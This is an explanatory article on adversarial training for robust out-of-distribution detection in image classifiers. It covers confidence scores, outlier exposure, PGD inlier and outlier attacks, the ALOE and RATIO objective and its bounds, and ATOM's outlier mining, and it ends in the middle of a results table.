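# Adversarial training on both inliers and outliers for robust out-of-distribution detection

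## How outlier detectors work and the two ways to attack them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to the kind of data that a machine-learning model learned from. A traffic-sign classifier will assign one of its known signs to any picture, even one of a mailbox, so a system that relies on the classifier needs a way to reject such pictures. Inliers, or in-distribution inputs, come from the distribution that the classifier learned to label, while outliers, or OOD inputs, come from some other distribution and belong to none of the known classes.

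The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence and reject any image that scores low. They do fairly well on ordinary images but very badly on images that someone has deliberately altered slightly, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training on both inliers and outliers defends against such changes. During training, an algorithm searches for the small changes to normal images and outliers that do the most harm, and the network learns to give the desired output despite them. Two methods from 2020, ALOE and RATIO, train this way.

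### Confidence as a detection score

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers for an image $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, $S(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$. With three classes, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the confidence is 0.94. Logits of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a confidence of only 0.45. Confidence is never below $1/K$, its value when all $K$ classes have equal probability.

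The detector accepts $x$ as an inlier if $S(x)$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\gamma$ and rejects it otherwise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that confidence can be useful for detection even when it is misleading at face value. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on pure random noise, but it was more confident on a random digit than on a random noise image about 90% of the time. Detection depends on how well the score ranks inliers above outliers, and ordinary training produces a good ranking without explicitly optimizing for it.

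The high confidence on unfamiliar images has several causes. One is the exponential in the softmax. With ten classes, a logit that leads the other nine by 5 yields a confidence of 94%. Another is that ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, over inliers only, so the loss does not constrain the output on any other kind of image.

High confidence on outliers also has a geometric cause. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes networks whose units replace negative values with zero (ReLU units), a very common design. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, then $\alpha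 x$ eventually stays inside a single region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. The paper proves that this happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part in a region.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and a large enough $\alpha$ takes them outside it, so the evidence for real images is empirical. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, averaged 0.95 confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

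### Outlier exposure

An obvious remedy is to show the network some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with auxiliary outliers, unlabelled images that stand in for the unknown outliers of the test. Their method, outlier exposure (OE), adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}, p(x))\big], \qquad H(\mathcal{U}, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

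Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D_{\text{in}}$ for the labelled inliers, $D_{\text{aux}}$ for the auxiliary outliers and $\mathcal{U}$ for the uniform distribution over the classes. The second term is the cross-entropy between $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's prediction. With ten classes, it is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1, and it rises to 4.15 when one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The coefficient $\lambda$ scales this term; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

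For CIFAR-10, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection, after removal of the pictures that also occur in CIFAR. The chance that a random inlier scored higher than a random outlier rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, averaged over several test sets of new outliers. The method also helped with outliers quite different from the auxiliary ones. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as auxiliary outliers became better at rejecting emojis.

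### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Outlier exposure asks for low confidence at the auxiliary images themselves and asks nothing about the images right next to them. Those neighbouring images matter because a network's output can change a great deal when every pixel changes a little. Research on such perturbations began with the class label, and the standard defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

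$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B(x,\epsilon)} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The set $B(x,\epsilon)$ contains the allowed perturbations $\delta$. Under the usual $\ell_\infty$ norm, these are the perturbations that change each colour value by at most the radius $\epsilon$ and leave $x+\delta$ a valid image. A radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make that loss small. This is standard adversarial training, which uses only inliers.

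No one can try every $\delta$, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a random allowed perturbation and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_t)\big)\Big)$$

Each update has three parts.

1. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction of change that raises the loss $L$.
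2. The step moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
3. The projection $\Pi$ puts the result back into the allowed set if the step has left it.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, the radius is 8, the step size is 2, and earlier steps have raised the pixel to 107. If the gradient is positive, the next step raises it to 109, and the projection reduces it to 108. The range of valid values can also limit the change. A pixel that starts at 3 cannot go below 0, although the radius alone would allow −5.

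PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so an error rate measured with it is a lower bound on the true worst case. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, which gave them some reason to think the bound was close. They conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

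### The inlier attack and the outlier attack

The same search works against a detector with a different loss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), who introduced ALOE in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, explained the two possible attacks with a stop sign and a mailbox. For a traffic-sign classifier, the stop sign is an inlier and the mailbox is an outlier. In an inlier attack, a small perturbation to the stop sign makes the detector reject it, and this false alarm keeps the system from responding to the sign. In an outlier attack, a small perturbation to the mailbox makes the detector accept it, which is a missed anomaly. The classifier then has to give the mailbox one of the known labels, perhaps "stop sign", and the system responds as if the sign were real.

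Against a confidence-based detector, both attacks are PGD with a suitable loss. For the inlier attack, Chen and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy $H(\mathcal{U}, p(x+\delta))$, which flattens the prediction and so lowers the confidence. For the outlier attack, they minimised the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is small when one class has nearly all the probability, whichever class that is. In both cases the attacker needs the network's weights to compute gradients.

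Chen and colleagues measured a detector's exposure to the two attacks with a robust detection error. Let $G(x) = 1$ mean that the detector accepts $x$ and $G(x) = 0$ that it rejects it, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of inliers and outliers. Then

$$L(P, Q; G) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\max_{\delta\in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\max_{\delta\in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta)=1]\Big)$$

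The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not, so an image counts as an error if any allowed perturbation fools the detector. If a detector rejects 5% of unperturbed inliers and accepts 15% of unperturbed outliers, its ordinary detection error is 10%. If allowed perturbations can make it reject 40% of the inliers and accept 80% of the outliers, its robust detection error is 60%.

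Chen and colleagues report the error at the best possible threshold. This error cannot exceed 50%, because a detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on inliers and is wrong on every outlier. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a radius of just 1/255 raised the error of plain confidence from 14% to 50%, so no threshold did better than accepting everything.

### Why attacking the label is something else

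Most work on adversarial images concerns attacks on the class label, but protection against those attacks does not necessarily protect the outlier detector. Consider a detector that accepts an image if its highest class probability is above 0.7, and an inlier with class probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, where the first class is correct. An attack on the label might change these to 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. The label is now wrong, but the detector still correctly accepts the image as an inlier. An inlier attack might instead produce 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, which causes the detector to reject the image even though the label is still correct.

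Experiments support this account. Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 test images so that the classifier would mislabel them, then ran nine outlier detectors on the results. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of these images as outliers, at thresholds that reject 5% of normal images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of attack on OSAD, a defence that trains on perturbed inliers and uses no outliers. The label attack cut classification accuracy to 41.9%, but a random inlier still scored higher than a random outlier 81.3% of the time. Under the attack on the detector, accuracy was 77.7%, but the inlier scored higher only 54.4% of the time.

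In a small artificial example in *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained tiny networks on points in a plane, with two square regions of inliers in the middle and two of outliers in opposite corners. They spaced the regions so that a perfectly robust solution existed. A network trained on perturbed inliers and clean outliers correctly classified every point within perturbation range of the inliers, but it mistook some points within range of the outliers for inliers. Perturbing only the outliers produced the opposite weakness. Only the network trained with perturbations of both was robust on both. Points in a plane are much simpler than photographs, but the example shows that one kind of robustness does not automatically bring the other.

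### Measuring detection, with and without an attack

Nearly all experiments on this subject use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random inlier gets a higher confidence than a random outlier. It doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores would give 50%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers, so lower is better. Some papers, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention.

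In a small example, 16 of 20 inliers have a confidence of 0.90, three have 0.70 and one has 0.50, while five outliers have 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The 16 most confident inliers score higher than all five outliers (80 pairs), the next three score higher than four each (12 pairs), and the last scores higher than three. The inlier scores higher in 95 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. Accepting 95% of the inliers, or 19 of the 20, requires a threshold just below 0.70. One of the five outliers is above that threshold, so the FPR95 is 20%.

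Suppose a small perturbation can shift any image's confidence by 0.20, although in reality the shift varies between images. An inlier attack lowers all inlier scores by that amount, an outlier attack raises all outlier scores, and a combined attack does both.

| Attack | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 20% |
| Inliers only | 73% | 40% |
| Outliers only | 73% | 40% |
| Both (combined attack) | 48% | 100% |

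The FPR95 rises under the inlier attack even though no outlier has changed, because the threshold has to come down to keep accepting 95% of the inliers, whose scores have fallen. The table also shows why a combined attack is harder to withstand. A single attack reverses the order of a pair if the inlier leads by less than 0.20, and a combined attack does so if the lead is less than 0.40. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say this in effect doubles the perturbation budget.

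An AUROC below 50% means outliers usually score higher than inliers, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the detector to accept low scores would not help, because it would then fail on unperturbed images, and an attacker who knew about the change could push the scores the other way.

Attacks can push the AUROC of real detectors far below 50%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the combined attack with a radius of 1/255 reduced the AUROC of plain confidence from 91.6% to 10.3%, and that of outlier exposure from 98.5% to 25.1%. Perturbing only the outliers can cause similar drops if the perturbation is somewhat larger. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, the paper that introduced RATIO, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) did this while limiting the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With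 a radius of 1, the AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.2% to 1.6%, and that of a network with outlier exposure fell from 96.5% to 8.7%.

Newer architectures and scores have not solved the problem. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, with confidence as its score and a radius of 8/255. Its AUROC was 97.5% on clean images, 44.8% under the inlier attack, 17.2% under the outlier attack and 0.2% under both together. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran the two single attacks at the same radius on CIFAR-10. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 27.9% under the inlier attack and 3.8% under the outlier attack. None of the seven existing detectors they compared, all of which work on an ordinarily trained network, stayed above 20% under the outlier attack.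 In both studies, the outlier attack harmed plain confidence more than the inlier attack did, probably because an outlier attack can raise confidence in whichever class is easiest, whereas an inlier attack has to keep confidence low in all classes at once.

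## The training objective that ALOE and RATIO share

ALOE and RATIO share an objective that has the two terms of outlier exposure, with a search for the worst perturbation inside each:

$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x,\epsilon_i)} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]}_{\text{inlier term}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x,\epsilon_o)} H(\mathcal{U}, p(x+\delta))\Big]}_{\text{outlier term}}$$

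The inlier term is the standard adversarial training loss, with perturbations of size at most $\epsilon_i$. The outlier term is weighted by $\lambda$, as in outlier exposure. It uses the perturbation of size at most $\epsilon_o$ that moves the prediction furthest from uniform, measured by the cross-entropy $H$. Both terms share the weights $\theta$, so one network has to give a confident, correct prediction everywhere near an inlier and a nearly uniform prediction everywhere near an outlier.

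Chen and colleagues describe the outlier search in words as maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is equivalent to maximising $H(\mathcal{U}, p)$, which is that divergence plus the constant $\ln K$.

ALOE uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and a single radius for both terms, 1/255 by default. RATIO uses the $\ell_2$ norm and two radii, which on CIFAR-10 are 0.25 or 0.5 for inliers and 1 for outliers. Augustin and colleagues note that the objective also works with other norms, including a different norm in each term.

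### From ACET to ALOE and RATIO

The robust outlier term came first. Hein and colleagues proposed it as adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) in the same paper as their theorem on ReLU networks. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2018 and at a conference in 2019. They used noise images as outliers. They made half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred both kinds to give them some larger structure.

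They also trained networks on the same noise without perturbing it. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on new noise images from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum with ten classes. But the low confidence did not extend to nearby images, and the average rose to 0.99 when PGD perturbed the noise within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3. With ACET, which trains on perturbed noise, the average was only 0.11 under the same attack.

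The outlier loss in the original ACET was the logarithm of the confidence, $\max_k \log p_k$. Augustin, Hein and colleagues found this harder to optimise and replaced it with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which a uniform prediction also minimises. They also replaced the noise with 80 Million Tiny Images and the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\ell_2$. They still called this version ACET, and it was still difficult to train. In March 2020 they added standard adversarial training on the inliers and called the combination RATIO, for robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution.

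ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, appeared in the same month. Chen and colleagues built it by combining outlier exposure with standard adversarial training. An early version of their paper cites neither ACET nor RATIO.

The joint objective also reversed ACET's treatment of perturbed inliers. Hein and colleagues noticed that ACET lowered the confidence on CIFAR-10 test images after an attack on the label, from 1.00 to 0.63 on average. They welcomed this because a confidence threshold could then catch some of the attacked images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly perturbed inlier is still an inlier and that the detector should accept it. The inlier term reflects this view by rewarding high confidence in the correct label for perturbed inliers.

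### Earlier methods as special cases

Several simpler methods are special cases of the joint objective. Setting a radius to zero removes an inner maximum, and setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the outlier term. One of these methods is AOE, a variant that Chen and colleagues trained to compare with ALOE.

| Setting | Method | Inliers in training | Outliers in training | Attack left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
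| $\lambda=0$, $\epsilon_i=0$ | Ordinary training | clean | none | both |
| $\lambda=0$ | Standard adversarial training | perturbed | none | outlier attack |
| $\epsilon_i=\epsilon_o=0$ | Outlier exposure | clean | clean | both |
| $\epsilon_i=0$ | ACET | clean | perturbed | inlier attack |
| $\epsilon_o=0$ | AOE | perturbed | clean | outlier attack |
| all positive | ALOE, RATIO | perturbed | perturbed | neither, by design |

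An attack is open here if the objective has no inner maximum over the images that the attack perturbs. Experimental results broadly match the last column. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATOM, a later method that, like ACET, aims for robustness on outliers only. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and a radius of 8/255, its AUROC was 72.8% under the outlier attack but 8.9% under the inlier attack.

Networks trained only on perturbed inliers have the opposite gap. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested six such CIFAR-10 networks, with images from ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and the entropy of the prediction as the score. Clean AUROC was between 82% and 84%. An attack on the outliers with a radius of 8/255 reduced it to between 64% and 68% for five of the networks and to 35% for the sixth.

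"Open" can therefore still mean partly protected, since five of those six networks stayed well above chance without having seen an outlier in training. Training on perturbed outliers can also protect inliers. In Augustin and colleagues' experiments, ACET classified 52.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a label attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, against 0% for an ordinary network, although the inliers it trained on were clean. They suggest that training on perturbed outliers makes the network's confidence less sensitive to spurious features in general.

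Perturbing only the inliers or only the outliers during training can also make the detector less robust to perturbations of the other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found this in an example with points in a plane, similar to that of Lyons Keenan and colleagues. Perturbing only the outliers moved the boundary of the accepted region closer to the inliers wherever outliers were nearby, so a smaller perturbation was enough to make the detector reject an inlier.

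### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose for now that the inner maxima are exact. Let $L$ be the worst-case loss of an inlier $x$, so that $-\log p_y(x+\delta) \le L$ for every allowed $\delta$. Confidence is at least as large as the probability of the correct class, which gives

$$S(x+\delta) \;\ge\; p_y(x+\delta) \;\ge\; e^{-L} \qquad \text{for all } \delta \in B(x,\epsilon_i).$$

A worst-case loss of 0.35 means the confidence is at least 0.70 throughout the ball. If $L$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half of the probability throughout the ball, so no perturbation within it can change the predicted label.

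The outlier bound takes one more step. Among all predictions with confidence $c$, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is smallest when the other $K-1$ classes share the remaining probability equally. Its value is then

$$h(c) = -\frac{1}{K}\Big[\log c + (K-1)\log\frac{1-c}{K-1}\Big].$$

This function increases as $c$ rises above $1/K$. If the worst-case outlier loss is at most $h(c)$, then no allowed perturbation can raise the confidence above $c$. For ten classes the values are:

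| Worst-case outlier loss | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 2.30 ($\ln 10$, the minimum) | 0.10 |
| 2.34 | 0.20 |
| 2.42 | 0.30 |
| 2.67 | 0.50 |
| 3.10 | 0.70 |
| 4.06 | 0.90 |

Near the minimum, a small increase in the loss can allow a large increase in confidence. A loss of 2.67 is only 0.37 above the minimum, but it allows a confidence five times that of a uniform prediction.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on a clean photograph of a ship and 0.15 on a clean photograph of a house number. If their worst-case losses are 0.35 and 2.67, an inlier attack can lower the ship's confidence no further than 0.70, and an outlier attack can raise the house number's no higher than 0.50. A detector with a threshold of 0.60 therefore classifies both images correctly even under the combined attack. If the ship's worst-case loss were 0.80, its guaranteed confidence would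 be only 0.45. The two ranges could then overlap, and the losses alone would not be enough to determine whether an attack can give the house number the higher confidence.

If an inlier and an outlier are so similar that some image lies within both of their balls, the bounds conflict, because that image cannot have a confidence of both at least 0.70 and at most 0.50. At least one of the two losses must then be high, whatever the weights are.

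A low loss limits the confidence, but a prediction can also have low confidence and a high loss. For example, a prediction might give five classes a probability of 0.199 each and the other five 0.001 each. Its confidence is only 0.199, so a detector would probably reject the image. Its cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is 4.26, higher than the 4.15 of a prediction with a confidence of 0.91, because the loss grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. The search during training can therefore choose a perturbation that pushes a few class probabilities close to zero and miss another that would make the detector more likely to accept the outlier.

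### Why the bounds are not a certificate

These bounds require the true worst-case loss, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. If PGD finds a loss of 0.35 for an inlier, the guaranteed confidence seems to be 0.70. If a better search then finds a loss of 1.20, the guaranteed confidence is actually at most 0.30. For the same reason, Augustin and colleagues describe their measured AUROC values under attack as empirical upper bounds, and they left provable guarantees open.

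Training also minimises an average over images, so some images can have a high loss even when the average is low. With a threshold of 0.50, an inlier is at risk only if its worst-case loss is at least 0.69. If the true worst-case losses of inliers average 0.20, then by Markov's inequality at most 29% of inliers can have a loss that high. For outliers, if the average is 2.40, at most 26% can reach the critical loss of 2.67. The robust detection error is therefore at most about 28%. This guarantee is weak for losses that look good, and it still assumes that the maxima are exact.

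The auxiliary outliers, finally, differ from those that the detector will meet in use. Chen and colleagues address this gap with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{aux}}(G)$ be the robust detection error of a detector $G$ on inliers and auxiliary outliers, and $R_{\text{new}}(G)$ its error when new outliers take the place of the auxiliary ones. Then

$$R_{\text{new}}(G) \;\le\; \inf_{G^*} R_{\text{new}}(G^*) + R_{\text{aux}}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}d.$$

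The first term on the right is the error of the best available detector. The quantity $d$ is small when every detector that outperforms another on the auxiliary outliers also outperforms it on the new ones, or does not do much worse.

They illustrate this with points in a plane. The inliers fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin, the auxiliary outliers fill an equal disk centred 3 units above the origin, and the new outliers fill one centred 3 units to its right. The detector accepts every point within some distance $r$ of the origin, and perturbations are at most 0.1 long. Robustness on the inliers requires $r$ to be at least 1.1, and robustness on the auxiliary outliers requires it to be below 1.9. With any $r$ in that range, the detector also rejects the new outliers when they are perturbed, although the two outlier disks do not overlap. If the auxiliary outliers were clean, the theorem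 would cover only clean new outliers, which is an argument for perturbing the auxiliary outliers in training. With real images, no one can compute $d$ for outliers that are still unknown, so the theorem shows how robustness could transfer but cannot be used to predict how much of it will.

### The mismatch between inlier training and the inlier attack

Training perturbs each inlier to make the network misclassify it, which usually makes one wrong class very likely. An attack on the detector instead perturbs an inlier to spread the predicted probability more evenly across the classes, so the network trains on a different kind of perturbation from the one it will face.

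This would not matter if the maxima were exact and the losses low, because the confidence floor $e^{-L}$ applies to every perturbation in the ball, including the one that flattens the prediction most. But the losses of real networks are often high. Ledda and colleagues collected 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that classify between 49% and 71% of test images correctly under a label attack with a radius of 8/255. On each of the remaining images, some perturbation gives a wrong class at least as much probability as the correct one, so the worst-case loss is at least 0.69 and the guaranteed confidence is at most 0.50.

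Ledda and colleagues argue that training against label attacks should help anyway. With two classes, a uniform prediction lies exactly on the decision boundary, so an attack that cannot change the label cannot make the prediction uniform. They also derive how such training changes confidence on clean images. If the correct label is A with probability $z$, and an attacker can shift the predicted probability by $\beta$, the best output for A is $z - \beta(2z-1)$. For $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.2$ this is 0.77, which an attack can lower to 0.57. The predicted label is still A, but the network is less confident even without an attack, which leaves a smaller margin between inliers and outliers.

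The boundary argument is weaker with more than two classes. With ten classes, the correct class could have a probability of 0.11 and the others just under 0.10 each. The label would still be right, but the confidence would be almost at its minimum. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

They tested this on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks. On 8,000 test images per dataset, they ran 150 steps of PGD towards the uniform prediction (the same loss as in Chen and colleagues' inlier attack) and also towards the most confident prediction. They then measured the gap between the two entropies. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can range from 0 to 2.30, the average gap was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the networks. The other network had a gap of 0.15, but they marked this result as unreliable because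 gradient-based attacks do not work properly on its architecture.

The attack affected some images much more than others, which the averages do not show. In four of the networks, most images had entropy near 0.1 before the attack. After the attack towards uniform, some images stayed near 0.1 while many others rose to about 1.6. Label robustness also did not reliably indicate confidence robustness. The network with the largest gap kept 64% of its labels correct under attack, and one with a gap of only 0.34 kept 52%. That second network was already quite unsure on clean images, so a small gap alone does not make a good detector.

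Azizmalayeri and colleagues directly measured how often an attacked inlier scores below an outlier, which entropy gaps do not show. They used CIFAR-10, an inlier attack of radius 8/255, and confidence as the score. They trained the first three networks in the table with perturbations of the same radius.

| Method | Perturbed in training | AUROC, clean | AUROC, inlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | inliers | 73.5% | 46.2% |
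| AOE | inliers | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| ALOE | inliers and outliers | 84.3% | 66.4% |
| ATOM | outliers | 98.3% | 15.6% |

The three methods that train on perturbed inliers lost between 18 and 27 points, and ATOM lost 83. Training against label attacks therefore seems to help against the detection attack, but only partly, since standard adversarial training ended below chance. ATOM faced 100 PGD steps and the other methods only ten, so the comparison is not exact. More steps could only have lowered the other methods' scores, though ten are probably enough to cause most of the drop. ALOE did better than AOE even though the two have the same inlier term and the attack did not perturb outliers. ALOE's clean AUROC was already six points higher, which accounts for about half of its lead under attack.

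One remedy is to train on the perturbations that attack confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tried a version of this for classifiers trained without outliers. Their underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the second most likely class, and discards any step that would change the predicted label. As a defence, they trained networks only on images that such attacks had altered to lower or raise confidence without changing the label. They tested this and a wide range of existing defences, and concluded that all had significant limitations. Matching the training perturbations to the attack removes the mismatch, but training must still reduce the worst-case loss, because the size of that loss determines how far an attack can lower the confidence.

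## Choosing outlier images and computing perturbations during training

For each batch, training on the joint objective first perturbs the images with PGD and then updates the weights. In pseudocode:

```
draw n_i labelled inliers (x, y) and n_o auxiliary outliers z

# weights fixed: search for harmful perturbations
for each inlier x:    d_x = search(x, inlier search loss, eps_i, T_i)
for each outlier z:   d_z = search(z, H(U, p), eps_o, T_o)

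# images fixed: update the weights
L = average of -log p_y(x + d_x) + lambda * average of H(U, p(z + d_z))
take one gradient step on the weights to lower L

search(image, loss, radius, T):
    d = a starting perturbation within the radius
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at image + d, for every colour value
        d = project(d + step size * direction(g))
    return d
```

In ALOE, `direction` keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In RATIO, it scales the whole gradient to length 1, which suits the $\ell_2$ norm, and mixes in some of the previous direction (momentum). Both methods update the weights using only perturbed images, except that RATIO adds a loss on clean inliers for the Restricted ImageNet dataset. Chen and colleagues' released code has one option that turns on the search and another that adds the outliers. ALOE uses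 both, and adding a third option that limits the search to inliers gives AOE.

### Where the outlier images come from

Both methods take their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images when the inliers are small pictures. Chen and colleagues used it with traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Augustin and colleagues used it with house numbers and the two CIFAR sets. The collection holds about 79.3 million colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. An epoch on CIFAR-10 covers 50,000 inliers and ALOE draws two outliers for each, so 100 epochs use about 10 million outliers, an eighth of the collection.

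CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, so Chen and colleagues first removed the shared pictures. Other photographs of ships and cats remain. If a ship photograph is used as an outlier, the outlier term trains the model toward a uniform prediction for it, while the inlier term trains the model toward a confident "ship" prediction for very similar pictures.

Restricted ImageNet needs a different source of outliers because its images are 224 × 224 pixels. The dataset groups some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, from "frog" with three original classes to "dog" with 118. Augustin and colleagues used all the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers.

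The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it about three months after ALOE and RATIO appeared. According to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), the withdrawal followed a study in which the doctoral student Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels. An automated process had collected the images by searching for nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators explained that the images were too many and too small for people to check reliably. They said the collection would not return, as Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* reported, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Repeating the original training exactly therefore requires data that the creators have asked everyone to stop using.

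Later experiments mostly use parts of ImageNet. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) ran ALOE with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet that is distinct from Tiny Images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used TIN-597, another set of natural images, for outlier exposure.

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), the same five researchers who developed ALOE, directly compared Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC as sources of outlier images. ImageNet-RC consists of random 32 × 32 crops from ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64. Some ImageNet classes overlap with CIFAR classes, but a random crop often misses the object, so they expected few of the crops to look like inliers.

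The change raised the AUROC of ACET under an outlier attack with a radius of 8/255 from 78.1% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.5% to 91.5% on CIFAR-100. Clean results did not always improve. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of ordinary outlier exposure rose from 3.7% to 9.7%. Results from before and after the withdrawal can therefore differ because of the outlier images alone.

### Selecting informative outliers

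ALOE and RATIO draw outliers at random from their collections. Chen and colleagues argue that this wastes most of the training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random outliers and scored 400,000 images from Tiny Images every ten epochs. The network soon recognised most of them as outliers with near certainty, and training on such easy images does little to help it place the boundary between inliers and outliers.

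ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) chooses outliers before every epoch. Its classifier has one extra class for outliers, and the predicted probability of that class is the outlier score. For the CIFAR datasets, ATOM chooses outliers in three steps.

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random and score them, unperturbed, with the current network.
2. Sort them from the lowest outlier score, where the network is most likely to mistake the image for an inlier, to the highest.
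3. Skip the first fraction $q$ of the list and keep the next 100,000 images for the coming epoch.

With $q = 0.125$, the setting for CIFAR-10, ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest candidates and keeps the next 100,000. It skips the hardest ones to avoid images that actually show an inlier class, which would be among them. PGD then perturbs half of the selected outliers in each training batch and leaves the other half clean.

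Chen and colleagues compared several values of $q$. On the CIFAR datasets, they also trained on random outliers with the same loss. The table gives the FPR95 (lower is better) under an outlier attack of radius 8/255.

| Outliers used | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0$ (hardest quarter) | 7.0% | 36.8% | 68.3% |
| $q=0.125$ | 39.6% | 20.6% | 34.7% |
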